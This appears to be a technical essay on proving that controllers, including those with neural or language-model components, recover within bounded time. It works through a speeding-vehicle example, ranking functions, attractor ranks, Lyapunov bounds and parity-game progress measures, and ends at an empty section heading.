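# Certifying that AI controllers recover within a bounded time

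## What it means to guarantee recovery within a bounded time

A controller is a device or program that observes a system and acts on it to maintain some condition, such as keeping a car under the speed limit, a drone clear of buildings or a database in a valid state. Sometimes a gust of wind, a steep road or a corrupted memory cell causes the condition to fail, and the controller has to restore it. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically instead of sampling their behaviour in tests, can prove that the controller will succeed and sometimes bound how long it will take. Many of these methods were first developed for ordinary programs and computer networks. Researchers now apply them to controllers that contain neural networks or language models, where testing alone leaves a lot of behaviour unexamined.

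### The closed loop and a vehicle that is going too fast

The proofs concern the closed loop, which is the controller and the system it acts on, taken together as one system that evolves step by step. The state of the loop is whatever one has to know now in order to work out what can happen next. Outside influences act on the loop too, and the disturbance set contains all the ones that the guarantee covers. Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, write such a system as

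$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k) + d_k, \qquad d_k \in D,$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $D$ is the disturbance set, and $f$ contains everything else, including whatever the controller does. The target set is the set of states in which the required condition holds. The recovery time is the number of steps from a violation until the state enters the target set.

A vehicle above its speed limit serves as a small running example. Let $x$ be its speed minus the limit, in whole units, so $x = -1$ means one unit below the limit. While the vehicle is above the limit, the controller removes 2 units at each step and a disturbance, such as a downhill slope, adds 0 or 1. This gives $x_{k+1} = x_k - 2 + d_k$ for $x_k > 0$, where $d_k$ is 0 or 1. The target set is $x \le 0$.

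From $x = 4$ on a level road, the excess goes 4, 2, 0 and the vehicle recovers in two steps. On a steady slope, it goes 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and recovery takes four. A guarantee has to hold for both runs and for every mixture of them. The guarantee depends on how much disturbance is allowed. If the slope could add 2 units a step, it would cancel the braking and the vehicle might never recover. Saoud and colleagues define the resilience of a system as the largest disturbance under which all of its runs still meet the requirement. For the vehicle at $x = 4$ with whole-unit disturbances, the resilience is 1 if the deadline is four steps and 0 if it is two.

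### Safety, liveness and deadlines

Computer scientists call the requirement that the vehicle never exceed the limit a safety property, and the requirement that it eventually come back under the limit a liveness property. Bounded recovery requires the vehicle to come back under the limit within $T$ steps.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions of safety and liveness that the field still uses. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property $P$ is a safety property if every run outside $P$ has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run in $P$. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run in $P$. The distinction therefore depends on what an observer could conclude after watching for a finite time, and *Quantitative safety and liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi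 and Sarac, 2023) still describes it that way.

A vehicle that exceeds the limit once has permanently violated "never exceed the limit", but even a million steps over the limit don't violate "eventually return", because the vehicle might return on the next step. Gärtner (1999), in *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments*, illustrates the same gap with a car at a red light, where a liveness property guarantees that the car will eventually get a green signal, but not when.

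With a deadline, the vehicle must be back within the limit no more than four steps after any violation. If an observer sees a violation and then four more steps above the limit, the run has broken the requirement, and nothing that happens later can change that. Every run that breaks the requirement contains such a finite stretch, so bounded recovery meets Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, discusses this effect for real-time systems, where a response within a fixed time "has many characteristics of safety". If the deadline is measured by a clock instead of in steps, and steps can become shorter and shorter, a run might take infinitely many of them without ever reaching the deadline. No finite observation would then reveal the failure. Henzinger therefore defines safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the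 progress of time. Counting steps, as in the vehicle example, avoids the problem.

A monitor running alongside the controller can detect a missed deadline, and a test can produce a counterexample. Neither is possible if the controller only guarantees recovery "eventually". Alpern and Schneider observe that safety proofs rest on an invariance argument (some fact stays true at every step), while liveness proofs rest on a well-foundedness argument (some quantity keeps falling and cannot fall forever). Proving a deadline takes more work than proving liveness alone, because the proof must also bound the number of steps. One way is to add a step counter to the state and show, as an invariant, that the counter never passes $T$ while the vehicle is still too fast. Another is to keep the falling quantity and work out how fast it falls, which is the idea behind ranking functions.

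Any run that recovers does so after some finite number of steps, so claiming that a bound exists adds information only when the same bound covers many runs. The vehicle recovers from every starting speed, but no single $T$ works for all runs, because an excess of $x$ units can take $x$ steps to remove. A usable guarantee must therefore either limit the starting states or give the bound as a function of the state.

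### Convergence and closure

A recovery deadline does not specify what the system does after it recovers. Dijkstra had already addressed both recovery and what follows it in a two-page article, *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (1974), about networks of small machines that can each see only their neighbours. He divided the states of the whole network into legitimate and illegitimate ones, and required every move from a legitimate state to lead to another legitimate state. He called the network self-stabilizing if, from any initial state and whichever machine happens to move next, it reaches a legitimate state after "a finite number of moves".

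His first construction is a ring of machines, each holding an integer from 0 to $K-1$, where $K$ is at least the number of machines. One special machine may move when its value equals its left neighbour's, and it moves by adding 1 to its value (wrapping to 0 after $K-1$). Every other machine may move when its value differs from its left neighbour's, and it moves by copying that neighbour's value. A state is legitimate when exactly one machine may move.

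Suppose three machines with $K = 3$ are in the state (0, 2, 0), with the special machine listed first. All three may move, so the state is illegitimate. If the special machine moves, the state becomes (1, 2, 0), in which the other two machines may move. If the middle machine then copies the special machine's value, the state becomes (1, 1, 0), and only the last machine may move. From then on, the machines move one at a time in order round the ring, through (1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1), (2, 2, 1) and so on forever.

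Dijkstra's article establishes that recovery takes a finite number of moves but gives no figure. In *Self-Stabilization Through the Lens of Game Theory*, Apt and Shoja (2019) showed that a ring of three machines in this construction needs at most two moves. They also used a termination argument to bound the number of moves the other machines can make while the special machine stands still. During that phase, the machine in position $i$ can adopt only the $i-1$ values that lay between it and the special machine at the start, so $n$ machines can make at most $n(n-1)/2$ moves, or 45 for ten machines. Apt and Shoja give an order of moves that reaches this bound, though it covers only one phase of the ring's behaviour and not recovery as a whole. *Loosely-self-stabilizing Byzantine-tolerant Binary Consensus for Signature-free Message-passing Systems* (2021) later treats the length of the recovery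 period as the main complexity measure for a self-stabilizing system.

Getting back now goes by the name of convergence, and staying back by the name of closure. *Benefit of Self-Stabilizing Protocols in Eventually Consistent Key-Value Stores* (2018) has compact definitions. Closure holds if every single transition that starts in the target set also ends there. Convergence holds if every run reaches the target set at some point. Closure is usually the easier one to check, since it involves one step at a time, while convergence involves whole runs. (Apt and Shoja use "closure" for reaching the legitimate states and "stability" for staying in them, so the word needs some care.)

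*Self-stabilizing Byzantine Fault-tolerant Repeated Reliable Broadcast* (2022) credits the terms "closure" and "convergence" to Arora and Gouda, whose own closure condition is broader. In *Closure and convergence* (1993), Arora and Gouda consider a system that faults move out of its legal set. Closure requires the state to stay within some larger set while faults continue, and convergence requires it to return eventually to the legal set once the faults stop. Gärtner illustrates a definition of this form with a toy program that switches a variable between 1 and 2. A fault can set the variable to 0, and a repair rule resets 0 to 1. The legal set is {1, 2}, and this kind of fault cannot push the variable outside the larger set, {0, 1, 2}.

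The condition that faults stop is easy to overlook. In the vehicle example, the slope never stops adding speed, and the controller recovers because it removes more speed than the slope can add. A recovery time proved on the assumption of no further faults is of little use where new faults arrive faster than the system recovers from old ones.

Whether the vehicle also stays within the limit depends on what the controller does exactly at the limit. If it brakes only when $x \ge 1$, the slope can add a unit at $x = 0$, and the vehicle is speeding again. If it also brakes at $x = 0$, and doesn't change the speed below that, the next value from $x = 0$ is $-2$ or $-1$. From $-1$ or lower, the slope can raise it to 0 at most, so the target set is closed. Both versions have the same recovery time from $x = 4$.

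### Recoverability and durability

Expecting a system to keep satisfying a condition forever after it recovers is often unrealistic. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of lane keeping, where a neighbouring vehicle or another disturbance may occasionally force a car out of its lane. The paper replaces "eventually" with a deadline $\alpha$ and "forever" with a duration $\beta$. Recoverability means the condition becomes true again within $\alpha$ of a violation, and durability means it then stays true for at least $\beta$.

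They write this in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for timed statements about signals such as speed or position. With its operators spelled out as words, the formula for a condition $\varphi$ is

$$(\text{not } \varphi) \;\; \text{until}_{[0,\alpha]} \;\; (\text{always}_{[0,\beta)} \; \varphi).$$

So $\varphi$ is false until some moment no later than $\alpha$, then stays true for a period of length $\beta$. Their illustration uses a signal $y$ with the condition $2 \le y \le 4$. Two signals leave this band at time $t_1$. One returns before $t_1 + \alpha$ and meets the recoverability requirement, while the other returns too late. Two other signals re-enter the band at time $t_2$, but only one stays inside long enough to meet the durability requirement.

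The "until" in the formula of Chen and colleagues means that only the first return to $\varphi$ counts. They chose this so that each violation has one unambiguous recovery time. A simpler formula would require only that some period of length $\beta$ with $\varphi$ true begin before $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 3$ seconds, and a signal re-enters the band at one second, leaves at two, and re-enters for good at three. It satisfies the simpler formula but fails theirs, because the first return lasted only one second.

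Chen and colleagues also score each signal with two numbers, which measure how long before the deadline it recovered and how far past $\beta$ the recovery lasted. In a simulated drone delivery, they set both bounds to 4 seconds and required a clearance of 1.5 metres from buildings. In the slowest recovery, the drone took 4.25 seconds to regain that clearance, a quarter of a second too long, and then kept it for 9.8 seconds. Improving one number can worsen the other. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up on controller design, describes a car that steers sharply back into its lane, overshoots and leaves it again, and a more cautious car that takes longer to return and then stays.

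A score of this kind measures one recorded or simulated run, so a good score on the drone's flight does not guarantee that the drone will recover in time on the next one. A certificate is a mathematical object, usually a function on states, with checkable conditions that, if they hold, imply the guarantee for every run that the disturbance set allows.

### Four kinds of time guarantee

"It recovers in about three steps" could mean several things, which differ enough to matter to an engineer. The table applies four kinds of guarantee to the vehicle at $x = 4$. The two rows that involve chance assume the slope adds 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently at each step.

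| Kind of guarantee | What it establishes | Vehicle at $x = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Every allowed run recovers within $T$ | 4 steps |
| Expected | The average recovery time is at most $T$ | 2.875 steps |
| Stated probability | Recovery within $T$ has probability at least $p$ | 3 steps, with probability 7/8 |
| Asymptotic | The state approaches the target set as time goes on | No number |

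Recovery takes two steps if the slope adds nothing in both of the first two steps, which has probability 1/4. It takes four steps if the slope adds a unit in each of the first three, which has probability 1/8. It takes three steps in the remaining 5/8 of cases, so the average is 2.875 steps.

The worst-case figure depends only on the disturbance set, while the expected and probabilistic figures also require correct probabilities. On a long descent, the slope may add a unit at every step. The vehicle then always takes four steps to recover, so the average of 2.875 is wrong for that road, but the bound of 4 still holds.

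Asymptotic guarantees are common in control theory, but they do not by themselves bound the recovery time. Suppose a different controller removes half of the excess speed at each step, with no disturbance and with fractions allowed. The excess goes 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on but never reaches zero, so the recovery time is infinite. If an engineer can accept an excess of 0.1, recovery takes six steps. Calculating that number requires knowing the rate of halving, which a proof that the excess tends to zero need not provide.

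Certificates also differ in the state from which they measure recovery time. Some start after a violation, for example with the vehicle over the limit at $x = 4$. Others start inside the safe set and cover only the return to a margin or a trusted mode. The vehicle might be at $x = -1$, which is legal but closer to the limit than its designers like, and the proof bounds the time until it is back at $x = -3$. Or a supervisor might hand control to a trusted, verified fallback controller while the speed is still legal, and the proof bounds the time until the vehicle reaches a state from which normal operation can resume. Researchers call all of these "recovery", but a proof that starts inside the safe set gives no recovery time for a vehicle already over the limit.

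## Ranking functions and worst-case recovery time

The usual way to prove a recovery time comes from proofs that computer programs stop. A program that must leave a loop is like a vehicle that must get back under its speed limit, with the states after the loop as the target set. Floyd gave the standard argument in *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) and credited the idea to Perlis and Gorn. The prover attaches to each point in the program an expression whose values lie in a well-ordered set (an ordered set with no infinite decreasing sequence, such as the positive integers), then shows that every command lowers the value. If the program ran forever, its values would form an infinite decreasing sequence, so it must stop.

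The ranking-function argument checks one command at a time to prove that every run terminates. Floyd noted that the most obvious ranking function is the number of steps left, or an upper bound on it. With that choice, the proof also bounds how many steps a run can take.

### The basic bound

For a closed loop, let $V$ be a function on states that is never negative. Suppose that from any state outside the target set, and under any disturbance in the disturbance set, one step lowers $V$ by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon > 0$. Consider a run from $x_0$ that is still outside the target set at steps $0, 1, \dots, k-1$. By step $k$, the value has fallen $k$ times, so

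$$0 \le V(x_k) \le V(x_0) - k\varepsilon, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad k \le \frac{V(x_0)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Recovery takes at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$ steps, rounded up. (Strictly, one could round down here. Rounding up also covers functions that are positive outside the target set but may go negative inside it, because the last step can then start from a value below $\varepsilon$.)

For the speeding vehicle, take $V(x) = \max(x, 0)$. From any $x \ge 1$, the next excess is $x-2$ or $x-1$, so $V$ falls by at least 1. The vehicle therefore recovers from $x = 10$ in at most ten steps.

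Papers define ranking functions differently, so reading the function's value as the worst-case recovery time can give a bound that is one step too low. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) requires the value to be nonnegative only when a pass through the loop begins. By that convention, $V(x) = x - 1$ is also a valid ranking function for the vehicle. Its value at $x = 10$ is 9, but recovery from there can take ten steps.

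The fixed amount $\varepsilon$ matters when values are real numbers. The controller that halves the excess speed, for example, lowers it at every step but never brings it to zero. With whole-number values, every decrease is at least 1, so this problem doesn't arise.

### Attractor ranks

The function $V$ above was a guess that happened to work. In a finite model, an algorithm can compute the best possible one. Write $f(x,u,d)$ for the next state when the controller takes action $u$ in state $x$ and the disturbance is $d$. Start with the target set, $A_0 = T$, and repeatedly add the states from which the controller can force its way into the set already built:

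$$A_{i+1} = A_i \cup \{x : \text{some action } u \text{ gives } f(x,u,d) \in A_i \text{ for every } d \in D\}.$$

The attractor rank of a state is the smallest $i$ for which the state belongs to $A_i$.

Computer scientists treat this as a game on a graph, in which one player tries to reach the target and the other tries to prevent it. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, 2023) traces such games from logic and automata theory to program verification. *Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) restates the construction for players who move in turn, and notes that its running time is linear in the number of edges. It counts each player's move as a separate step, so if the controller and the disturbance each move once per control step, an engineer has to halve the count to get the number of control steps.

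The rank of a state is its exact worst-case recovery time. From a state of rank $i$, the controller can take the action that put the state in $A_i$, which leads to a state of rank at most $i-1$ under every disturbance, so the loop reaches the target set within $i$ steps. If a state is not in $A_i$, then for every action some disturbance leads to a state outside $A_{i-1}$. Repeating this argument shows that, whatever the controller does, some run is still outside the target set after $i$ steps, so no controller can guarantee recovery in fewer steps than the rank.

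The construction for the vehicle limits the model to excesses of up to 20 so that it is finite. While the vehicle is speeding, the controller's only action is to remove 2 units.

| Excess $x$ | Possible next excess | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 or 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 or 9 | 10 |

At $x = 2$, one of the two successors is 1, which is outside the target set, so $x = 2$ is not ranked until the second round. Each larger excess is ranked one round later than the one before it, and $x = 10$ gets rank 10. On a level road the excess would go 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 and recovery would take five steps, so the slope doubles the recovery time that an engineer can guarantee.

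In a finite model, the sets must stop growing, because each round that changes anything adds at least one state. If $n$ states lie outside the target set, every ranked state has rank at most $n$. From any unranked state, some sequence of disturbances can keep the loop out of the target set forever. So in a finite model, a controller that guarantees eventual recovery also guarantees it by a computable deadline.

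The controller has to choose an action that lowers the rank at each step. *Symbolic Planning and Control Using Game Theory and Grammatical Inference*, a 2012 paper on planning, observes that a strategy that only keeps the player inside the attractor may not bring the player to the target. A controller following such a strategy could move forever among states from which it could recover.

### Whether the controller or the disturbance goes first

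The definition of $A_{i+1}$ requires a single action that works against every disturbance. This fits a controller that reads its sensors and commits to an action before the road disturbance for that step occurs. If the controller can measure the disturbance before it acts, a weaker requirement is enough, because it can choose a different action for each one.

Whether the controller measures the slope before braking can determine whether any guarantee exists. Suppose the vehicle has to match the speed of another vehicle exactly, so that the target set is $x = 0$ alone. At each step the controller can remove 1 or 2 units, and the slope adds 0 or 1. At $x = 1$, a controller that measures the slope first removes 1 unit on a level road and 2 on a slope, and it recovers in one step. A controller that has to brake first can't guarantee recovery from any state outside the target set, because whatever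 it removes, the two possible slopes lead to two different values of $x$, and only one of them can be 0.

A controller that measures the disturbance before acting is never slower to recover than one that can't, because any action that works against every disturbance works for both. Ranks computed for the controller that measures first may therefore be too low for the other. In the games of Bose and colleagues, each vertex of the graph belongs to one player, which makes the order of moves explicit.

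### A disturbance that removes the bound

Now let the slope sometimes add 3 units. From $x = 1$, the next excess can be $-1$, 0 or 2. Since 2 is outside the target set, $x = 1$ is not added to $A_1$. No larger excess is added either, so the construction stops.

No other choice of $V$ gives a bound either. The excess can now go from $x$ to $x+1$, so $V(x+1) \le V(x) - \varepsilon$ would have to hold for every $x \ge 1$. Then $V(1)$ would be at least $k\varepsilon$ for every $k$, which is impossible. If the large disturbance is rare, the average recovery time may still be finite.

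A limit on how often the large disturbance occurs restores a worst-case bound. Suppose it can happen at most $m$ more times, and treat $m$ as part of the state. The function

$$V(x, m) = \max(x, 0) + 2m$$

falls by at least 1 at every step. An ordinary step lowers the excess, and a large disturbance raises the excess by 1 but lowers $2m$ by 2. From $x = 10$ with three large disturbances left, recovery takes at most 16 steps. That bound is exact, since the vehicle can climb to 13 in three steps and then need 13 more. Arora and Gouda's condition that faults eventually stop does similar work in proofs of convergence, but it needs a number attached before it can yield a deadline.

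### Lexicographic rankings

If the vehicle can instead suffer at most $m$ more large disturbances, but each can add any amount to $x$, recovery is still certain. To prove this, we can rank the state by the pair $(m, x)$ in dictionary order, where $x$ matters only when the values of $m$ are equal. Every step lowers the pair, because an ordinary step lowers $x$ and leaves $m$ unchanged, while a large disturbance lowers $m$. Floyd already used this order on tuples of nonnegative integers. It is well-founded, so the pair cannot fall forever.

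This lexicographic ranking proves that recovery eventually happens, but it doesn't give a recovery time. For example, from $x = 10$ with one large disturbance left, the disturbance might add 50 units or 5 million.

Li and colleagues give a small program that shows how these types of ranking differ. While $x > 0$, it replaces $x$ by $x - y$ and then $y$ by $y + 1$. If $y$ starts negative, $x$ grows at first, but $y$ eventually becomes positive and $x$ then falls until the loop ends. No single linear function $ax + by + c$ works as a ranking, but a pair does, with first component $1 - y$ while $y \le 0$ and 0 afterwards, and second component $x$.

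The sum of the components is not always a bound on the number of passes. From $x = 10$ and $y = -100$, the pair is $(101, 10)$, with sum 111, but the loop runs 202 times. This happens because $x climbs to 5,060 during the first hundred passes, and the starting pair doesn't account for that increase.

A lexicographic ranking function gives a numerical bound on recovery time if its later components are bounded. If the function is a pair $(a, b)$ of nonnegative integers and $b$ never exceeds $B$, then $V = a(B+1) + b$ falls by at least 1 at every step, so its initial value bounds the number of steps. In the example, $B = 5{,}060$, which gives a bound of 511,171 passes. This bound is correct but about 2,500 times too large.

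A bound on recovery time can grow very quickly with the starting state. *Efficient Algorithms for Checking Fast Termination in VASS* (2017) studies programs that change several counters by fixed amounts. It presents a three-counter program that has a lexicographic ranking made of linear functions but takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. A controller with a short linear ranking of this kind may therefore still recover slowly.

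### Step bounds from geometric decay

Control engineers often prove convergence with a Lyapunov function, a nonnegative function of the state that decreases as the system settles, much as stored energy does. It gives a step bound if the rate of decrease is known. Suppose that outside the target set each step multiplies $V$ by at most $\lambda$, where $0 < \lambda < 1$, and that the target set contains every state with $V \le c$, for some $c > 0$. As long as the run has not recovered, $V(x_k) \le \lambda^k V(x_0)$. If $V(x_0)$ is above $c$, recovery therefore takes at most

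$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln (V(x_0)/c)}{\ln (1/\lambda)} \right\rceil$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up.

For the controller that halves the excess speed, $V(x) = x$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. From $x = 4$ with a tolerance of $c = 0.1$, the formula gives 5.32, which rounds up to the six steps counted earlier. As $c$ shrinks to zero, the bound grows without limit.

This is Floyd's argument again, with $\ln(V/c)$ as the ranking function and $\ln(1/\lambda)$ as the amount by which it falls at each step. Using $V$ itself as the ranking function would give a looser bound. While the excess is above 0.1, each step removes at least 0.05, so the basic formula gives $4/0.05 = 80$ steps.

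When a disturbance persists, the recovery time is bounded only if the tolerance is larger than the level at which the disturbance balances the decay. Suppose each step halves the excess and the slope then adds at most 0.05. On a steady slope that adds the full 0.05 at each step, the excess approaches 0.1 from above but never reaches it, so the vehicle never recovers to within the tolerance of 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.2, the excess falls from 4 through 2.05, 1.08, 0.59, 0.34 and 0.22 to 0.16, so the vehicle recovers in six steps.

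Roozbehani, Megretski and Feron (2011) applied Lyapunov functions to computer programs in *Optimization of Lyapunov Invariants in Verification of Software Systems*. They treat a program as a dynamical system and use convex optimisation, a class of numerical problems that computers solve efficiently, to search for a function that satisfies a decrease condition along every run. The extended version of the paper derives explicit bounds on the number of iterations. For a program with several loops, the bound is the sum of the maximum number of passes around each simple cycle in the program's graph.

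### Searching for a ranking function automatically

Attractor computation visits states one by one, and a model with real-valued variables has infinitely many. The usual alternative is to fix a template, which is a formula with unknown coefficients, and search for coefficients that satisfy the ranking conditions. For the vehicle, the template $V(x) = ax$ must fall by at least 1 whether the excess drops by 2 or by 1. This requires $2a \ge 1$ and $a \ge 1$, so the smallest solution is $a = 1$.

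Larger problems go to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that takes a logical formula containing arithmetic and either finds values that make it true or establishes that none exist. *Synthesising Interprocedural Bit-Precise Termination Proofs (extended version)* (2015) explains that a single ranking function always exists for a terminating program, but it may have to be nonlinear, which SMT solvers handle much less efficiently. Tools therefore tend to use templates for lexicographic combinations of linear functions, even though these are the hardest rankings to get a numerical bound from.

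Li and colleagues replace the template with a language model. In their tool, RAINFALL, the model writes a candidate ranking function into the program as code. A symbolic verifier then checks that the model left the original program unchanged and included every required condition, and that the conditions hold. If a check fails, the tool sends the diagnosis back to the model for another attempt. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 C programs. RAINFALL and PROTON 2.1, the winner of a 2026 competition for termination tools, together proved 346. Because the verifier checks every candidate, a bad guess by the model wastes time but does not produce a false proof. The method covers only programs with a single loop, ignores integer overflow, and does not involve designing a controller.

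Huang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis with Inductive Proofs for Piecewise Linear Systems*, search for the controller and its proof together. They divide the state space into cells. The controller is a table with one input per cell, and the ranking function $V$ assigns a whole number to each cell. The solver also looks for an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves. The conditions are:

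- The invariant contains every initial state and no unsafe state, and each step from inside it ends inside it.
- $V$ is 0 on the goal cells and nowhere else.
- $V$ never rises from one step to the next.
- From any cell of the invariant outside the goal, $V$ is strictly lower after $k$ steps, for a fixed $k$.

The system then reaches the goal in at most $k \cdot V(C)$ steps from cell $C$. Allowing $k$ steps for each fall in rank gives the solver more freedom but multiplies the bound by $k$. The third condition also makes the set of rank-0 states closed, since a state of rank 0 can only lead to another state of rank 0.

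The difficulty is computing which cells the system can reach from a given cell, so Huang and colleagues solve two approximate versions of the problem. The stricter one overestimates the reachable cells, so any controller it yields is correct. The looser one underestimates them, so if it has no solution, no controller of the chosen form has a proof of the chosen form. If neither result is conclusive, the algorithm divides the cells more finely and tries again. It is certain to finish only if the problem is robust, meaning roughly that a small change in the model would not change the answer.

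They tested the method on a simulated vehicle with a position, speed and heading, which had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The controller table had 768 cells, and the solver CVC4 handled about 7,000 constraints in ten minutes. The solver found a controller for some layouts and proved for others that no controller of the chosen form existed. The model is deterministic, so the step bound does not account for gusts or slopes. The bound also applies to a piecewise linear approximation of the vehicle's motion.

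Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games*, do include an opponent. One player, Reach, tries to enter the target set, and the other, Safe, tries to stay out of it. Their ranking certificate is a function $f$ on states with three conditions:

1. $f$ is nonnegative at the initial state.
2. If Safe moves from a non-target state with $f(s) \ge 0$, then every possible next state $s'$ satisfies $0 \le f(s') \le f(s) - 1$.
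3. If Reach moves from such a state, then at least one possible next state satisfies the same inequality.

Reach wins within $f(s_0)$ moves by always choosing a successor that satisfies the third condition. The conditions can be satisfied even if Reach can't win from some states, because $f$ can be negative there. Attractor ranks satisfy these conditions. So do many functions that overestimate the time, and some of those are simple polynomials that a solver can find.

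Chatterjee and colleagues also show where such certificates fail. In one game, Safe first sets $x$ to any real number, and Reach then lowers it by 1 per move until it is negative. Reach always wins, but no single number bounds the length of the game from its starting state. Limiting the size of the disturbance does not guarantee such a bound. In a second game, Safe picks $x$ between 0 and 1 and loses immediately if it picks 0. Another quantity, $y$, starts at 1 and falls by $x$ at every move until it is negative. Safe can make this game as long as it likes by picking a small enough $x$. If every nonzero choice had to be at least 0.01, 101 reductions would always suffice.

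They prove that a certificate exists whenever Reach can win and Safe has finitely many options at each move. *Countdown games, and simulation on (succinct) one-counter nets* (2020) similarly notes that every winning state has a finite attractor rank if each state has finitely many successors.

To find certificates, the algorithm writes both $f$ and Reach's strategy as polynomials with unknown coefficients. It then turns the three conditions into constraints, uses algebra to eliminate the "for every state" parts, and passes the result to an SMT solver. Any certificate and strategy it returns are correct. If the variables range over a closed and bounded set and a polynomial certificate and strategy exist, the algorithm will find them once the user allows polynomials of high enough degree.

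The main test was the Cinderella–Stepmother game. Five buckets of capacity $U$ stand in a circle. In each round the Stepmother pours in one litre, divided as she likes, and Cinderella then empties two neighbouring buckets. The Stepmother wants an overflow, so she is the Reach player. She can win for any $U$ below 2 by keeping two non-neighbouring buckets level. Cinderella can empty only one of them, and the other holds 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8 of a litre and so on, until one more litre overflows it. The new tool solved every version of this game in under a second, including one that left the gap between $U$ and 2 as a symbol. Two earlier tools, GenSys and rpgsolve, exceeded the five-minute limit at $U = 2 - 10^{-10}$.

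At that capacity the strategy wins on the 35th pour at the latest. Chatterjee and colleagues' certificate is proportional to the remaining height divided by $2 - U$, so it starts in the tens of billions. It is good evidence that the Stepmother wins, but it gives only a very loose estimate of how long she takes.

Their other benchmark is closer to a control problem. A robot adds up to one litre of two chemicals per turn, and a fault leaks in up to 0.2 litres of each. The tool solved it in 44 seconds, while GenSys ran out of time. The paper's main text sets a goal of ten litres with at least 10% of the first chemical, but its formula requires more than 90%. The robot can't guarantee that with the stated leaks. If the fault adds 0.2 litres of the second chemical every turn, the first makes up at most 85% of the mixture by the time there are ten litres. The 44-second result is presumably for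 the 10% version, which is much easier for the robot.

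## Progress measures for recovery that must happen repeatedly

A ranking function covers one recovery, and the proof ends when the loop enters the target set. If violations recur, this can make a bad controller look good. Suppose a speeding vehicle can get under the limit in two steps by braking gently, or in one step by braking hard, which burns out the brakes. The one-step recovery time for hard braking is correct, but on the next downhill slope the vehicle speeds up again and never gets back under the limit.

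A proof about repeated recovery therefore has to cover the compliant states too. No function with well-founded values can decrease at every step of an endless run, so the measure must be allowed to rise after each recovery so that it can fall again after the next violation. It must also rule out any step from a compliant state to one from which the loop cannot recover. Progress measures are rankings that may rise only at certain states, which are determined by a rule from parity games.

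### Parity games

In a parity game, two players move a token around a finite graph. Here the vertices are states of the closed loop and the players are the controller and the disturbance. Each state belongs to one player, who chooses where the token goes next. Every state has at least one outgoing edge, so a play goes on forever. Keiren's *The Small Progress Measures algorithm for Parity games* includes the outgoing-edge condition in its definition of a parity game.

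Each state also has a whole-number priority. The controller wins a play if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, and the disturbance wins if it is odd. Higher priorities do not affect the result, and neither do priorities that occur only finitely many times, even a million.

Two priorities are enough for the commonest recovery requirements:

| Compliant states | Violating states | The controller wins if |
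|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | the run is compliant infinitely often |
| 2 | 1 | the run has only finitely many violating steps |

The first row allows violations to recur forever as long as each one ends, while the second requires them to eventually stop for good. A third assignment gives priority 0 to states in which a fault has just occurred, 1 to other violating states and 2 to other compliant ones. The controller then wins if faults recur forever or if violations eventually stop. This is close to Arora and Gouda's convergence, which requires recovery only once faults stop.

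Some papers, including Srivathsan's *Solving parity games using progress measures*, let the highest priority decide instead. Under that convention, giving violating states priority 1 and compliant states priority 2 describes the first requirement in the table but not the second. Subtracting every priority from an even number at least as large as all of them converts between the two conventions.

### The measure and its conditions

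*Small Progress Measures for Solving Parity Games* (Jurdziński, 2000) introduced the kind of certificate that most later work builds on. The certificate assigns each state $v$ a tuple $\rho(v)$ of nonnegative integers, with one component for each odd priority. (Some presentations, such as *Solving parity games* (Mukund, 2006), keep a component for every priority, but those for even priorities can stay at zero.) Tuples are compared in dictionary order, starting with the component for priority 1. States from which the controller has no guarantee get a top value, written $\top$.

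The conditions compare the two ends of an edge. If an edge leads from $v$ to $w$ and $v$ has priority $p$, the comparison uses only the components for priorities up to $p$ and ignores the rest. On those components,

$$\rho(v) \ge_p \rho(w) \;\text{ if } p \text{ is even}, \qquad \rho(v) >_p \rho(w) \;\text{ if } p \text{ is odd}.$$

The condition must hold for at least one outgoing edge at a state where the controller moves, and for every outgoing edge at a state where the disturbance moves. A state with value $\top$ satisfies the condition whatever its successors are, but an edge from a state with a value below $\top$ to a state with value $\top$ does not satisfy it.

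With odd priorities 1 and 3, for example, a value is a pair such as $(2, 5)$. From a state of priority 3 with this value, the run may move to $(2, 4)$ or $(1, 9)$, but not to $(2, 5)$. From a state of priority 2, only the first component counts, so the run may move to $(2, 100)$. From a state of priority 0, neither component counts, so the run may move to any value below $\top$.

To see why this proves that the controller wins, suppose it starts from a value below $\top$, always follows an edge that satisfies the condition, and still loses. The lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is then some odd number $q$, and after some point no lower priority occurs. From then on, every comparison includes at least the components up to $q$, so that part of the tuple never rises, and it falls each time the run visits priority $q$. It would therefore have to fall infinitely often, which is impossible.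 This is the usual argument for ranking functions, applied only to the components up to $q$.

### Computing the least measure

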